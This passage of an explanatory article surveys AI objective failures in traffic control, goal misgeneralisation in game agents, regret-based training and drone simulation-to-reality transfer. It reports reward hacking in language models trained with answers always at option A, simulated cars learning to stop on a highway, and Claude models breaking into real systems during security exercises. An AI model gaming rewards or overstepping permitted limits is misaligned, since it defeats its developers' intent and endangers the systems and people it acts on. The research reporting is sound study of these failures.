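because the chance of arriving on red is the red time divided by the cycle length, and the average wait on red is half the red time. With 45 seconds of red in a 60-second cycle, the average is about 17 seconds. If engineers double the cycle to 120 seconds to let longer platoons of cars through, and keep the same 15 seconds for walking, it rises to about 46 seconds. Suppose the change saves 1,000 drivers ten seconds each but costs 300 pedestrians 29 seconds each. An evaluation of vehicles would show a saving of 10,000 seconds. Counting everyone would leave 1,300.

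These figures are invented, and no source reports how Surtrac changed pedestrian waits in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University later said the system senses pedestrians, bicycles and public transport as well as cars, and Stephen Smith, who led its development, worked on making the signals friendlier to pedestrians. Detecting pedestrians helps them only if the schedule also gives some weight to their time. Dutch cities have long used sensors to give priority to cyclists and pedestrians, as Popular Science notes, so signals neglect pedestrians because of the objective chosen, not because of the technology.

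### Fewer stops with Google's Green Light

Google's Project Green Light recommends changes to the timing of existing traffic lights, which city engineers can accept or reject. It bases its recommendations on a model of traffic at intersections that uses driving patterns from Google Maps. By May 2025 it was working in 18 cities and covered 114 intersections in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that these intersections are in 20 neighbourhoods.

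Google says Project Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10%. These results are weaker than they may sound. According to Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the figure for stops comes from the company's own early comparison of traffic before and after tests in 2022 and 2023, and it modelled the emissions instead of measuring them. "Up to" also describes the best cases, not the average intersection.

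The number of stops is an incomplete measure because a short stop counts as much as a long one. Suppose a new timing plan spares 300 drivers on a main road a ten-second stop each, but makes 50 drivers on a side street, who already had to stop, wait 90 seconds longer. The number of stops falls by 300, but total waiting time rises by 1,500 seconds. Traffic data could show this loss, since the side-street drivers may also use Google Maps, but data on driving would not show longer waits for pedestrians.

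Human approval makes a harmful recommendation easier to stop. According to Google Research, city officials can track the estimated effects on emissions and traffic flow after they change a light. But if they judge a plan mainly by those two measures, they may approve the same mistake an automatic controller would make.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The largest road test of using cars to control traffic took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. It aimed to reduce stop-and-go waves, which start when one driver brakes, the next brakes slightly harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels back through the traffic. A car that keeps a steadier speed and leaves room in front can absorb part of the wave.

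Researchers from several universities put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on five days. *Control of multi-agent systems*, a 2023 review, reports almost 300 cameras along the road and more than 150 trained drivers, who remained in the cars. The team tested controllers based on mathematical traffic models as well as ones that used AI. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* also describes a mix of algorithms, so the overall results don't measure what the learned controllers achieved alone.

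In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a driving policy in a one-lane simulation. They replayed the recorded movements of real cars on Interstate 24, and the policy drove some of the cars behind. With 4% of cars under its control, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. The saving remained when they added lane changes. Training on recorded traffic exposes the policy to realistic waves, but the replayed cars cannot react to its driving, and the one-lane simulation has no ramps that it could block.

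On the real road, the controlled cars made up about 5% of the traffic. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* reports that they smoothed traffic waves and reduced fuel consumption for all vehicles, but gives no figures. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, puts the energy saving at 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. That is a large effect for so few vehicles, but it isn't a figure for the whole highway.

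Fuel use can be a bad objective too, because a car can save fuel by not moving. The Berkeley researchers wrote that when fuel saving dominated the reward, their simulated cars learned to stop in the middle of the highway. They responded by limiting the gap to the car ahead and penalising fuel use among the human drivers behind, so that a controlled car could not save energy by making them use more. The stopping behaviour is the closest a deployed project comes to the blocked ramp, and the researchers found it in simulation, before the cars reached the road. Even with those corrections, an energy figure doesn't show whether people behind a controlled car took longer to get to work.

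Learned policies have since been used more permanently on the same interstate. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes policies that set the speed limits on electronic signs, with hand-written safety rules that can overrule them. Those rules can block an unsuitable speed limit, but they cannot correct an objective that fails to account for some of the people affected.

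### Hangzhou and the autonomous city

Alibaba launched Hangzhou's City Brain in 2016. The system uses traffic cameras and other data to adjust signals, alert police to crashes and clear a path for ambulances. Alibaba reported that traffic in one trial district sped up by about 15%, and that the city fell from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. The reported speed gain doesn't show that City Brain optimised average speed, which was the wrong objective in the merging experiment, or that anyone waited longer as a result. The ranking is also a loose measure of the software's effect, because Hangzhou expanded its metro in the same years and traffic changed in other cities.

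In *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, argues that cities are moving from automation, in which machines carry out tasks people have defined, towards autonomy, in which AI systems make decisions about how the city runs. His examples include self-driving cars, service robots and city brains. If he is right, residents need to know who is responsible for those decisions and whether anyone can still reverse them.

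The main objection to this account is that it treats the software as too independent. Caprotti and Liu, in a 2022 study of Hangzhou, describe City Brain as a joint product of government, business and the people who use it. On that view, officials and companies can say "the AI decided" to avoid responsibility for their own choices, including what to measure and whose delays to count. The evidence from deployed systems mostly supports this objection. Engineers approve Green Light's recommendations, drivers sat in the Nashville cars, and public agencies chose to pay for Pittsburgh's signals.

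The merging experiment also gives Cugurullo's argument some support. Nobody chose to block the ramp when they made average speed the objective. That strategy appeared only once the model was capable enough to find it. A city council could vote on how many seconds of a driver's time are worth a minute of a pedestrian's, and engineers could put that ratio into the objective. The engineers would still have to check whether the system was blocking ramps.

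## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

The policy that blocked the ramp was trained on a flawed reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent competently pursues a different goal that earned just as much reward in training. Investigators have not attributed any of the Uber, Amazon or Waymo failures to goal misgeneralisation. The clearest evidence for it comes from games, where researchers can control everything an agent encounters in training and then change one thing.

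### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts, but always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

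In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, since a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so its small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

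Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have. That agent may therefore have been slightly attracted to coins, though not enough to pursue them.

Instead of learning to get the coin, the agent might have learned to head for the wall where the coin used to be, or simply to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to move right. The training method also produces a "critic", a second function that estimates how well the agent is doing. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, whether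 or not there was a coin there. The agent and the critic had trained on the same correct reward but learned different wrong goals.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that could find a coin anywhere.

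The 100,000 different layouts taught the agent to run and jump well, but they could not teach it to pursue the coin, because the coin was at the end of every one. About 2,000 levels with the coin moved largely corrected this.

A little variety in training does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

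### Why a correct reward is not enough

In every CoinRun training level, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the far end would have earned the same 10 points, so the reward did not favor either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this condition: a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in all the training distributions. Neither more training of the same kind nor more accurate measurement of the reward can remove the ambiguity.

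The outcome then depends on which goal the agent finds easier to learn. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed an idealised agent that picks at random from a fixed set of strategies, while training adjusts the probability of each. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r, and have probabilities w₁ and w₂. In this model,

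rate of change of ln(w₁ / w₂) = (w₁ − w₂) × (r − average reward)

If strategy 1 starts ahead, its lead grows as long as worse strategies keep the average reward below r. Suppose an agent starts out running for the end of the level 30% of the time, going for the coin 10% of the time and blundering the other 60%. By the time training has cut the blundering to 1%, the agent runs for the end 95% of the time and goes for the coin 4% of the time. Its preference for the end over the coin has grown from three to one to about 24 to one, even though both goals earned the same reward. Real networks don't choose from a fixed list of strategies, but the model illustrates how training can turn a slight initial preference into a firm one.

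It is hard to predict which goal training will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so network type alone does not explain the difference.

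Brown and Young ran a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, most of them in two stages with two different objects. Then they put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including many it had never seen. The agents showed consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have, rather than the erratic choices expected if they had merely become confused. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs held back for testing.

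The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second goal was unrelated. An agent retrained on a corrected task may therefore keep part of its old goal. The evidence is limited to one kind of maze and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

In one respect, goal misgeneralisation is easier to detect than reward misspecification. The policy that blocked the ramp scored well on its training reward, so measuring that reward could not reveal the problem. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on its training reward as soon as that goal and the intended one require different behaviour. Engineers can notice the low score if they can still measure the reward once the system is in service.

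### Too many shields and a bad guide

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent itself caused the change that exposed its wrong goal. The agent moved around a grid, where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The best plan was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once the monsters were gone.

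The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps and tested it in episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent learned to value shields highly. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem, because those agents had experienced a grid without monsters. Only the length of the episodes had changed between training and testing, so a test programme of short trials would have missed the failure.

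Another agent, which Shah and colleagues had not designed to fail, had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the penalties it was receiving, so it had the information it needed to stop.

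With its view turned upside down, the same agent got stuck. This was a failure of capability, and it did little harm, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero. When the agent followed the bad guide, it used its skill at getting around obstacles and collected penalties as a result.

Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples do not show how common it is. They recommend more varied training but acknowledge that designers would have to anticipate which features of the world might change.

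### Training where the agent falls furthest short

If designers can't anticipate the revealing situations, perhaps an algorithm can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested this idea in mazes. A level is revealing when the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, as in a maze with the cheese away from its usual corner.

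Ordinary training can provably fail when few levels reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are revealing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops when the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well stop at that agent. After deployment, when most levels might be revealing, the same agent could fail nearly all the time.

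Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far a policy falls short on a given level:

regret = best possible average score on the level − the policy's average score on it

A mouse that always runs to the top left corner of its maze scores 1 if the cheese is there. Its regret, the best possible score minus its own, is then 0. If the cheese is somewhere else the mouse could reach, it scores 0 and its regret is 1. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy scores 0, so the regret is 0. An algorithm that looks for high regret therefore finds the mazes that expose the wrong goal, while one that looks for low scores would waste time on impossible mazes.

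Minimax regret training is meant to minimize a policy's largest regret across all mixes of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This result applies when the policy can observe the whole level, and a slightly weaker one holds when it can't.

In practice, the algorithms only approximate the ideal. The simpler of the two they tested, called PLR, keeps a store of useful levels and alternates between two steps:

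1. It generates new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the current policy on them without training, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret.
2. It draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them and updates their regret estimates. As the policy improves on a level, the level's regret falls and others can take its place.

The second algorithm, ACCEL, adds a third step, in which it makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training and estimates the regret of the edited versions, so it can fill the store with variations on a difficult level.

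The baseline was domain randomisation, here meaning training on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from one in 10 to one in 100,000. The three tasks were reaching cheese that was usually in a corner, reaching cheese that was usually on a dish, and opening chests with keys.

| Training method | Share of revealing levels at which it learned the right goal |
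|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | About 10% for the corner and the chests, 1% for the dish |
| All the regret-based methods, corner task | 1%, and less for some of them |
| ACCEL with exact regret, all three tasks | Every share tested, down to 0.001% |

The figures for domain randomisation suggest that the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The result for ACCEL is impressive, but it relied on knowing exactly what the best possible score was. The researchers could calculate that score because their mazes were small, but nobody can calculate it for a drive across a city.

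When the algorithms don't know the best possible score on a level, they have to estimate it from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. That estimate can be far too low. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. The algorithm will discard the level just when training on it would help the agent most. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

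PLR also cannot find revealing levels if the training mix contains none, and ACCEL can find them only if its edits can create them. If a drone simulator cannot produce a crane, neither algorithm can select a level with one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is still correct in the revealing levels, but these are the unusual cases where designers are most likely to have got it wrong.

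### What an adaptable agent must know

Moving the coin worked because it separated the cause of the reward from something that merely accompanied it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents what affects what, and how strongly, so unlike a record of what usually occurs together, it can predict the result of changing something.

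The shifts in the theorem are changes to one variable that do not depend on the others, such as fixing its value or moving an object by a set distance, and random mixtures of such changes. Suppose that under every one of these shifts the agent satisfies

average score ≥ best possible average score − δ

Then one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policy alone. For small δ, the model's error is at most proportional to δ, and it is zero if the agent is perfect. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those where the numbers cancel exactly.

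The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a car that can't see behind a parked van and should brake if the chance of a pedestrian there is above 10%. Let p be the chance the car's policy implicitly assigns to a pedestrian in normal conditions. Now tell the system that someone will deliberately place a pedestrian there on a fraction q of occasions and leave the rest to chance. It should brake once

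q + (1 − q) × p > 10%

If it starts to brake when q reaches 5.3%, p must be about 5%. Repeating the test with and without rain would show whether the policy treats rain as affecting the number of pedestrians. With enough such tests, an observer could work out the whole model.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under shifts to every variable that affects its score. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the model.
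- The agent knows which shift has taken place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the shift for itself needs at least as much causal knowledge.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise, the agent could always do the same thing and would not need to know anything.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its score. This fits tasks such as labelling an image, but not CoinRun or driving, where each move affects what happens next.

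Richens and Everitt expect that the last assumption can be dropped, because it mainly simplifies the proof. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), has a similar result for agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals. It also shows that an optimal agent that only looks one step ahead does not need to learn how its actions change the world.

The theorem rules out an agent that adapts to everything while relying only on coincidences in its training data, but it doesn't guarantee that varied training will produce a causal model. An agent can't reliably distinguish between two causal explanations if its training data doesn't. A good causal model doesn't ensure a good goal either. Richens and Everitt also proved that an agent can use the same model to pursue any objective that depends on the variables in it, so an agent could know that the coin and the wall are separate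 things and still run to the wall.

### Tests on language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) looked for the same failure in language models, using a close counterpart of CoinRun. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

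The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose A 99% of the time and got only 26% of the answers right. The same model scored about 67% when the options in its training problems were shuffled. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 31%. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain which models did so, as Mishra and colleagues note, and all these models are small by current standards.

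Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. Another AI model judged that on 66% of the test problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave reasoning that supported the correct answer but then picked a wrong option. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this on 19% of the problems. The true rate is uncertain, but both checks found far more of these cases than in the same model trained on shuffled options.

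Retraining on shuffled problems helped unevenly. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of a small set of questions from other subjects. Early goals persisted similarly in Brown and Young's mazes. A model can therefore seem fixed on the task used to retrain it but keep the habit elsewhere. Always choosing A is closer to a shortcut than to a goal, though, because it takes no skill, whereas the CoinRun agent had to use the skills it had learned to reach the wrong place.

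Barzdukas and colleagues set out to make training on one set of tasks damage performance on another. They trained a small model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the rest. As Alice, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions when they were labelled A, but it had stopped answering as Bob. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their setup is artificial, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

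Some evidence also comes from language models without such modifications. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in simple grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. The researchers guess that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training had given it something like the excessive interest in keys that Langosco and colleagues produced on purpose by training an agent where keys were scarce and testing it where they were plentiful.

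In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions had described the exercises as simulations, and some of the models discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents are not clear examples of goal misgeneralisation.

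Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single one. The same biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it on a separate test, which may partly explain why newer models do better. As with the moved coin, the kind of variety in training seems to matter. Before the incidents, the company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

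## Drones trained in randomised simulation

In the maze experiments, domain randomisation often failed to teach the right goal when revealing levels were rare. It has a better record in teaching drones to fly. One crash can destroy a drone, so researchers usually train its policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But no simulator matches a real drone exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's appearance or physics at random during training, in the hope that the policy will handle the real world as one more variation.

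### How it works

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose what to vary, such as wall colours or motor strength, and set a range for each.
2. For each simulated flight, a program draws a random value from every range.
3. A single policy trains on all of these flights, and the training method raises its average score across them.
4. Engineers load the policy onto a real drone, usually without training it further.

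Varying the appearance of the simulation helps a policy that uses camera images. If the walls change colour on every flight, the policy can't use wall colour to navigate and has to rely on something more stable, such as the shape of the room. Varying the physics, such as thrust, air resistance or motor delay, changes how the drone responds to a command. One kind of variation can't replace the other, so a policy trained in a thousand differently painted hallways may still overshoot a turn if the real motors respond more slowly than the simulated ones.

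### From hallways to racetracks

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) was an early success. Sadeghi and Levine built virtual hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, and trained a policy to avoid collisions in them without using any real images. The policy scored 1,681 possible flight directions from one camera image at a time.

On a real drone, the policy trained with reinforcement learning hit something six times in 164 metres in one university building and four times in 55 metres in another. A simpler policy that only looked for open space had 13 and seven collisions over similar distances. Both policies had trained in simulation, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of reinforcement learning.

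In a separate test of the benefit of randomisation, Sadeghi and Levine compared how well several networks marked open space in 620 real images. The network trained on randomised hallways did better than networks trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of one of the test buildings, so in this case variety mattered more than realism.

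On one flight, the drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway and so looked like open space. Researchers rarely trace a drone's crash to missing training examples, but Sadeghi and Levine attribute this one to the lack of such structures in training. Training had not included stairs either, but stairs look like an obstacle with open space above them, and the drone rose with each step. It flew halfway up a staircase before a safety limit on its altitude stopped it.

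*Deep Drone Racing* (2019) applied the method to racing by varying the lighting, the viewpoint, the background and the look of the gates that drones must fly through. On real tracks, the resulting policy performed about as well as one trained on real data.

In 2022, a drone called Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it could neither avoid the other drone nor slow down to protect a lead.

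Kaufmann and colleagues corrected Swift's simulator with real flight data rather than randomising the drone's physics. They flew an early version of the policy for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They used the recordings to model the errors in the simulated physics and in the drone's own position estimates, added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

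Swift's developers also compared it in simulation with a policy trained using domain randomisation. That policy could not finish a lap once the physics or the sensor readings became more realistic, whereas Swift finished in every setting. But the developers had set up the randomised policy themselves as a baseline, and other researchers have since raced real drones using policies trained with randomised physics.

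The 50 seconds of data came from one track, and Swift's perception system relied on the track looking as it had in training. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that a change in lighting could make the system fail, and suggested training the gate detector in more varied conditions.

### One network for two drones

A policy corrected with data from one drone may not work on another. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a single network at Delft University of Technology to race two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch. The smaller drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the larger one.

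They compared this general network with specialists trained for one drone each. For a specialist, they measured the drone's physical properties and varied each one by up to a fraction p:

simulated value = measured value × random number between (1 − p) and (1 + p)

The small drone measured 14.3 on the paper's scale for thrust relative to weight, and the large one measured 27.1. When each specialist network trained on values within 30% of its own drone's, the small drone's specialist saw values from 10.0 to 18.6 and the large drone's saw values from 19.0 to 35.2. These ranges don't overlap, and each specialist crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights with the other drone. The general network, trained on values from 10 to 30, crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights with the small drone and 1.2% with the large one.

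The researchers then flew the networks on real drones. The table gives averages over three 12-second flights.

| Network | Small drone: gates passed | Small drone: speed (m/s) | Large drone: gates passed | Large drone: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no variation | 6 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Specialist, 10% | 39 | 7.1 | 46 | 8.7 |
| Specialist, 20% | 35 | 6.5 | 48 | 8.1 |
| Specialist, 30% | 37 | 6.4 | 42 | 7.0 |
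| General network | 31 | 6.4 | 46 | 7.8 |

The specialists trained without variation were the fastest in simulation, but they were the only networks that failed on the real drones, where they soon missed gates or crashed. A team that chose its network by simulated speed would have picked one of these.

On each drone, the general network was about 10% slower than the specialist trained with 10% variation. It passed a fifth fewer gates than the specialist on the small drone but about as many on the large one.

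A simple calculation shows why covering more conditions costs speed. The fastest a drone can take a turn is

speed = √(radius of turn × sideways acceleration)

A policy that has no information about its drone's strength has to fly slowly enough for a weak one. Allowing for 10% less acceleration cuts the safe speed to √0.9, or 95%, of the maximum, and allowing for 30% less cuts it to √0.7, or 84%. Going from 10% to 30% variation should therefore reduce speed by about 12%. The actual specialists lost 10% of their speed on the small drone and 19% on the large one. The estimate matches these results only roughly, partly because training varied many properties besides thrust.

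Wider coverage doesn't always make a policy slower, though. On the large drone, the general network was faster than the specialist trained with 30% variation. One possible reason is that the specialist's training varied each motor's effect separately, so it had to learn to control lopsided drones, while the general network's training kept the four motors similar.

A policy that could work out which drone it was flying would not need such wide margins. Ferede and colleagues tried giving the network its recent actions, its recent states or even the drone's true properties, but none of these clearly helped. *RAPTOR* (2025) had more success with a network that has a memory. The method trains a separate teacher policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trains one small network to copy them all. This network adapts within milliseconds of flight and has flown ten real drones weighing from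 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The tests covered set paths and wind but not racing, so they don't show whether memory removes the loss of speed.

### The Abu Dhabi races

In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi tested racing drones under less familiar conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned external positioning systems. The Delft team's system, MonoRace, won the main time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). The published results list no finishing times for the final.

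The team trained several networks, most of them with 40 to 50% variation in the drone's physical properties. The fastest, trained with only 15% variation in propeller thrust, finished two laps in 16.56 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights. Randomisation does not explain all of the difference in time, because the team also changed the rewards and other settings.

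Bahnam and colleagues found that their randomised simulator predicted real lap times well but real crash rates less well. It did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the crashes. A simulator can therefore be good enough to train a winning policy but still predict poorly how often that policy will fail.

Some of the crashes happened because the accelerometer could measure only up to 16 g. Thrust, vibration and noise together exceeded that limit in hard manoeuvres, and the false readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. The network that won the time trial crashed on two of its seven flights for this reason. The sensor hadn't broken, so this was a functional insufficiency. The problem was addressed with a software rule rather than more varied training. When the accelerometer's reading differed greatly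 from the value predicted by a model of the drone's physics, the software used the predicted value. The network completed all three flights with the new rule.

A human pilot won the next contest, in January 2026. A drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute set the championship's fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026). It then lost a best-of-nine final 5–4 to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim after clipping a gate in the last race.

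In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, said that lighting that was not in the drone's training can affect its camera, and that disturbances from a nearby drone can make it lose control. The team trains with disturbances, she said, but sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight". She was speaking about the system in general, and no published account establishes why the drone clipped the last gate.

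Other drones were a problem at both events. In 2025, MonoRace flew into another team's drone during a four-drone race because it had no way to detect or avoid other drones. Dajani reports that in a four-drone race in 2026, two drones clipped gates almost at once and a third spiralled off course.

### Varying tracks and opponents

A simulator can vary the other drones that a policy encounters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) first tested policies trained alone. When four copies of one such policy raced in simulation, they all took the same path and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

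Four policies trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly, but when each raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. Each had apparently learned its partners' habits rather than how to avoid drones in general. The best results came from training against a varied group of opponents, including earlier versions of the policy and policies that had trained alone. This halved collisions compared with training alone, and the average lap took only 0.03 seconds (about 0.6%) longer.

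The improvement carried over to a human opponent, although all the training opponents were artificial. In five real one-on-one races against Schaepper, one of the pilots Swift had faced, the policy finished every time, despite one mid-air contact, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. However, a motion-capture system tracked the drones, and the policy received every competitor's position and velocity, so it did not have to spot them with a camera. In simulated races with eight drones, twice as many as in training, average race completion fell to 56%.

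*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) varied the track during training. A policy trained on one track in effect memorises a single path, and it can crash if someone adds a gate along that path. In simulation, such policies completed none of the unfamiliar tracks, while a policy trained on many tracks completed 69.8% of them. The policy trained on many tracks flew 14.5% slower on average than policies trained specifically for each track, and its laps took 9% longer on one track and 37% longer on another.

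Green and colleagues drew a smooth random curve and placed gates along it. When gates were placed completely at random instead, many tracks were impossible to fly or taught the policy little, so its best score, which combined success and speed, was half as high. They also replaced a track once the policy had stopped improving on it. This resembles selecting levels by regret, but it does not require calculating the best possible lap for every track.

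Training with more variety reduced speed by between under 1% and about 15% in these studies, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the drones and tests differed. Still, the improvement that sacrificed the least speed came from variation that the policy could observe and respond to. A drone that can detect its rivals' positions can fly at full speed until one gets in the way, whereas one that has no measure of its own strength must fly cautiously all the time.

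### What random variation misses

Randomisation covers only what engineers decide to vary. Sadeghi and Levine changed wall textures, lighting and furniture, but no setting of their simulator produced a reflective glass door. Similarly, earlier racing studies mostly used tracks without obstacles, according to Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), who added random obstacles to training in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*. Investigators have not linked Amazon's crane and cable collisions to training data, but a drone could not learn to avoid cranes or cables in a simulator that had none.

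Wider ranges don't solve this problem. Varying the thrust by 50% instead of 30% gives the policy more practice with weak and strong motors, but it still won't encounter any glass.

Rare combinations of conditions are a separate difficulty. Suppose a simulator varies five conditions independently, and each is severe on 10% of flights. All five will be severe at once on about one flight in 100,000, so a million training flights will include about ten such cases. Those ten flights will have little effect on the average score that training tries to raise.

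Independent sampling can also make a combination of problems much rarer in training than in reality. On MonoRace's drone, a badly placed camera cable corrupted images mainly during hard acceleration, when the accelerometer also gave false readings. (The cable was a hardware problem, so it falls outside ordinary operation.) Suppose both problems affect the same 10% of a real flight. A simulator that switches each on independently 10% of the time will combine them only 1% of the time. The policy will train often on each problem but rarely on both together, when neither sensor can make up for the other.

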